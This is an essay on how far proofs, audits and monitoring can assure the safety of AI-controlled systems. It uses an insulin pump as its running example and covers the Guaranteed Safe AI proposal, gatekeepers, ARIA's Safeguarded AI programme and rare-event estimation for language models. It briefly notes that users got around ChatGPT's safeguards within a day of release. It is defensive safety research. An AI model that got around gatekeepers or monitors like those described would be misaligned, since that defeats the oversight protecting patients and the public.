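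The 90% claim itself implies that an alarm is improbable, as long as the outcomes are recorded properly, so an alarm is evidence against the claim. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence for the claim, because the test may have little power to detect the change that actually occurred.

However, no sampling scheme can include patients who haven't arrived yet, and the regress does seem harmful in their case. An audit can show that the sets covered 90% of last month's patients. To apply this result to next month's patients, the hospital has to assume that nothing will change in between, and monitoring can only limit how long it acts on that assumption after it becomes false. If a laboratory confirms diagnoses in two days, the hospital uses unreliable sets for a few days. But if the hospital forecasts relapse within a year and sees 200 patients a day, it would issue 73,000 forecasts before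 it had a full year's follow-up on the first.

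## The dispute over proofs that rest on a model of the world

No audit can include patients who haven't arrived yet. An alternative is to describe the ways a system's surroundings could behave, including in situations nobody has recorded, and prove that the system is safe whenever they behave in one of those ways. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose this for AI systems, including ones powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. They think testing alone can't justify enough confidence in such systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

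### World model, specification and verifier

Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump and sets a new dose every five minutes. The proposal has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. Here it describes how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. It may be a limit on a probability, for example that blood sugar falls dangerously low on at most one day in 1,000.
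- The verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification in the world model, ideally with a certificate that other people can check.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a state and an action determine a set of probability distributions over what happens next, as in an interval Markov decision process. This lets the model include events whose probabilities nobody knows. Suppose the risk of dangerously low blood sugar is 0.05% on a day when the patient eats lunch and 0.3% on a day when they skip it. If the patient skips lunch one day in five, the overall risk is 0.8 × 0.05% + 0.2 × 0.3% = 0.1%, which just meets the specification. If nobody knows how often the patient skips lunch, the verifier has to allow for a patient who always skips it, and the system then fails the specification because the risk is 0.3%. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour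 this way. The model lists the things people might do without predicting which they will choose, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. The lower grades rely on increasingly thorough testing. At level 6, the verifier's estimate would become correct if it ran forever, but nobody knows how wrong it is when it stops. Value iteration has this weakness. At level 8, the verifier also reports how much it has left uncovered after a finite time. At level 9, it gives a sound bound, which the true probability in the model never exceeds, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read. They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee, but their definition of a guaranteed safe system also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit. That definition seems too lenient for a pump that has to set a dose within five minutes.

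### From the proof to the patient

A proof about the pump's world model shows that a real patient is safe only if four premises are true:

- Whatever really happens is something the world model allows.
- The specification covers the harm that people care about.
- The verifier's bound is correct for the model.
- The pump the patient wears is the one in the proof, and no dose bypasses the check.

Most of the dispute concerns the world model. Critics doubt that anyone can model the dangers people fear most from AI accurately enough. One application that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest is an AI system that checks whether a DNA sequence could be used to cause harm. Predicting what a new virus would do to a person seems to require simulating the human body, which has tens of trillions of cells. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple bacterial cell was a notable achievement,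 and biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a similar objection to an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines that verify their products are safe.

Defenders of the approach reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it covers everything that could happen. The pump's model needn't predict a patient's blood sugar if it gives a correct upper limit on how much one unit of insulin can lower it. The specification can also be narrower. A biosafety board could list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. That proof requires a model of the machine, not of the human body. The reply is good, but a proof that the machine makes only listed sequences establishes much less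 than a proof that nothing it makes can hurt anyone. The board still has to decide which sequences are harmless.

A model that leaves nothing out may be too broad to prove anything useful. If the model for an insulin pump allows patients to inject any amount of extra insulin by hand, no controller can be proved safe. If the model excludes this, the proof assumes that patients never do it. The main question is whether a model can be broad enough to include what really happens and narrow enough to give a useful bound. That seems achievable for an insulin pump or an electricity grid, but very doubtful for a chatbot that talks to millions of people.

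Dalrymple and colleagues have two further replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This isn't convincing, because a planner only needs to predict what will happen along the path it has chosen, whereas a safety proof has to cover every path. The planner's knowledge may also be stored in a network that nobody can interpret. The second reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true but doesn't show that a proof is the best use of those beliefs.

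Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is that with a world model, a specification and a verifier, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme on these ideas, Ammann largely agrees about where the problem ends up. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, so people need to audit these. The remaining disagreement is about whether moving the problem is worthwhile. It is worthwhile when the premises are easier to check than the original claim, as with a list of permitted sequences, but not when checking the model is as hard as checking the system.

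Hatfield-Dodds also argues that neural networks with billions of parameters are far too large for verification tools. This objection to the verifier has a better answer, because nobody has to verify the network if each output can be checked before use. The AI proposes a dose together with a certificate that the dose is safe in the world model, and a small program, often called a gatekeeper, checks the certificate before the pump delivers the dose. As with certificates for Markov decision processes, it doesn't matter how the AI found the answer. Progress in automated theorem proving makes such certificates easier to produce, but theorem proving can't establish how a patient's body responds to insulin.

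The specification can fail even if the model is perfect. If it only forbids overdoses that cause low blood sugar, an insulin pump that never delivers insulin satisfies it, but the user could die of high blood sugar. Adding a limit on high blood sugar fixes this. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this would need a very detailed world model and that people disagree about what counts as harm. They point out that other approaches to AI safety also require a statement of what the system should do. However, that statement can be less complete when a method relies on people's judgement of individual cases than when it relies on a proof.

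Finally, a patient may be unable to tell whether a proof is about the pump they are wearing. A cryptographic signature can link a certificate to a particular program, but the patient still has to trust that the hardware runs that program and that nobody has tampered with it. Ammann lists this as an open problem.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding work on these ideas in mid-2024, through a £59 million programme launched by Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams joined in April 2025 to develop methods for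 providing such guarantees.

The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025 it cancelled a phase in which a dedicated team would have trained AI systems to use its tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that phase went to tools for writing models and checking proofs. In 2026 the programme dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its main focus. Its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight new projects with £22 million in funding, on problems such as containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. Existing physical projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, are continuing to their scheduled end.

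Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. In a plan for the programme, Ammann acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient instead, and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, not to any failure to model the physical world, so they don't show that the critics were right. But the critics' main objection is weakest for software, because engineers can describe a program and its inputs precisely. Success with software would show that AI can produce proofs using few resources, but would reveal little about whether anyone can model a patient or an economy. The programme still includes work on that question. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theoretical work on models that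 safely overestimate what could happen in many different fields, and Ammann wants these models to represent uncertainty both with and without known probabilities.

### Adding doubt about the premises to the bound

Even a proof's supporters will have some doubt about its premises, and that doubt has to be included in the final risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how, using calculations about whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth as a test case. Let $X$ be the harm and $A$ the event that the argument is sound, which for a proof about the world includes all its premises being true. Then

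$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

If the proof shows that $P(X\mid A)$ is at most $b$, it follows that

$$P(X)\le b+P(\text{not }A).$$

Suppose a proof bounds the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and someone is 99% confident in its premises. The proof then supports a bound of only 0.000000001 + 0.01, or about 1%. Improving the proved bound to one in a trillion would make practically no difference.

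The 1% is only an upper bound, because a false premise doesn't necessarily lead to harm. Ord and colleagues give an example in which an argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The total risk is just over one in a million, which is much lower than one in 1,000 but about 1,000 times the one in a billion that the argument gives. The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed needs its own justification. A proof can't supply this, because it doesn't cover what happens when its premises are false.

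Doubts of around 1% are reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite studies of hospital drug charts that imply errors in about 1% to 2% of doses, even though lives are at stake. They also divide an argument into its background theory, its model and its calculations, which shows what formal verification can contribute. Suppose the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model has a 99% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the calculations have a 99% chance of being correct. The chance that something is wrong is then about 2.1%. If a proof assistant raises confidence in the calculations to 99.999%, that chance falls to about 1.1%. Almost all of the remaining doubt concerns the model, so checking the calculations again would barely reduce it.

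Doubt about a model also grows with the length of time a proof covers. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a proof covering $n$ steps supports only a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ that the specification holds. If each step is a dose given every five minutes and $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000, that probability is 97% for one day but only 42% for 30 days. They suggest authorising a system for a limited period and requiring a new verification before it continues. If the model is faulty, this helps only if something would reveal the fault before the new verification.

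### When a proof still lowers the risk

A proof can be useful even if doubt about its premises is much larger than the bound it proves. Suppose the pump has a 5% chance of seriously harming a patient over its lifetime, and a proof reduces this to nearly zero if its premises hold. If the premises have a 1% chance of being false, and the risk in that case is still 5%, the total risk is about 0.01 × 5% = 0.05%. The proof has reduced the risk a hundredfold, although the upper limit given by the formula is 1%.

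People may take more risks because they have a proof. Suppose the premises have a 20% chance of being false, and the hospital stops checking on patients because it trusts the proof, which raises the risk of harm to 50% if the premises are false. The total risk is then 10%, twice what it was without the proof. The premises may also fail in the most dangerous situations, such as when a patient is seriously ill.

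Monitoring makes sense even for a system with a guarantee, because the guarantee may rest on a false premise. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest comparing observations with the world model's predictions and switching to a simpler backup when they disagree. This can make harm less likely when a premise is false, but only if the fault shows up in time and the backup doesn't depend on the same premise.

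A second argument can also help if its flaws are independent of the first's. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01%. However, two proofs that rest on the same world model share its errors, even if different teams wrote them and different proof assistants checked them.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to combine two safeguards without assuming that they fail independently. It applies when one of them is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails when needed. Suppose the pump's AI controller would let blood sugar fall dangerously low on one day in 10,000, but a simple cut-off stops the insulin in time if it works. Engineers have verified the cut-off and are 99% confident that it is perfect. If it is, the patient is safe. If it isn't, assume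 the worst, which is that it fails every time the controller does. The risk is then at most

$$0.01\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

per day. Difficult days tend to make several versions of a program fail together, but they can't affect whether the cut-off is perfect, because that is a fixed property of its design. Greater confidence in a proof is valuable here. If engineers can raise their confidence in the cut-off from 99% to 99.9%, the bound falls by a factor of ten.

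The multiplication assumes that both figures are known. Suppose the engineers are equally likely to have understood the problem well or badly. If they understood it well, the controller fails on one day in 100,000 and the cut-off has a 0.1% chance of being imperfect. If they understood it badly, the figures are one day in 1,000 and 10%. Multiplying the average figures gives about 26 in a million, but the correct bound is the average of the two products, about 50 in a million. "Perfect" also depends on a model of the patient. Insulin keeps working for hours after an injection, so a cut-off that meets its specification may still act too late. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, extend the approach to a safeguard that is only "quasi-perfect".

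### Estimating a probability without proving a bound

For a large neural network, a useful bound may be impossible to prove in practice, and testing can't measure very rare failures. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, are looking for a method between proof and testing. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea, called a heuristic argument, in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A heuristic argument uses a system's structure to estimate a probability, and treats quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Mathematicians often reason this way informally, for example when they estimate how common a pattern is among the prime numbers.

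Suppose a network recommends a dangerous dose only when two of its internal signals are both high, and each is high in 1% of cases. These facts prove only that the network recommends a dangerous dose in at most 1% of cases, because the signals could always be high together. Assuming the signals are independent gives an estimate of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%. If someone then finds that both signals depend on the same sensor, and that the second is high in 20% of the cases where the first is, the estimate rises to 0.2%. The proof would still hold after this discovery, but its bound of 1% is five times the new estimate.

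Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted an algorithm that takes a quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns a best estimate. They listed properties it should have, such as that the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, but they knew of no algorithm that had them all. The algorithm also has to resist misleading arguments, since someone could mention only the connections that lower an estimate. A 2024 paper by Christiano and others proposed also requiring that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. This resembles calibration, because a forecaster who knows that their forecasts are usually too low should raise them.

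Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested related methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outcomes in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often small language models would produce particular words too rare to show up in ordinary sampling. One group of methods extrapolated from the models' internal activity, in one case by treating two parts of it as independent. Another group searched for inputs that made the rare word more likely, then corrected their estimates for this bias. Both groups did better than ordinary sampling, but the search methods did best, so extrapolating from internal activity had not yet shown an advantage over improved sampling.

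Heuristic arguments would remove the need for a proved bound, but they would still require a description of the AI's surroundings. Wu and Hilton made their estimates for inputs drawn from distributions they had specified. To estimate how often the pump's AI would choose a dangerous dose, someone would still have to describe the patients who will use the pump.
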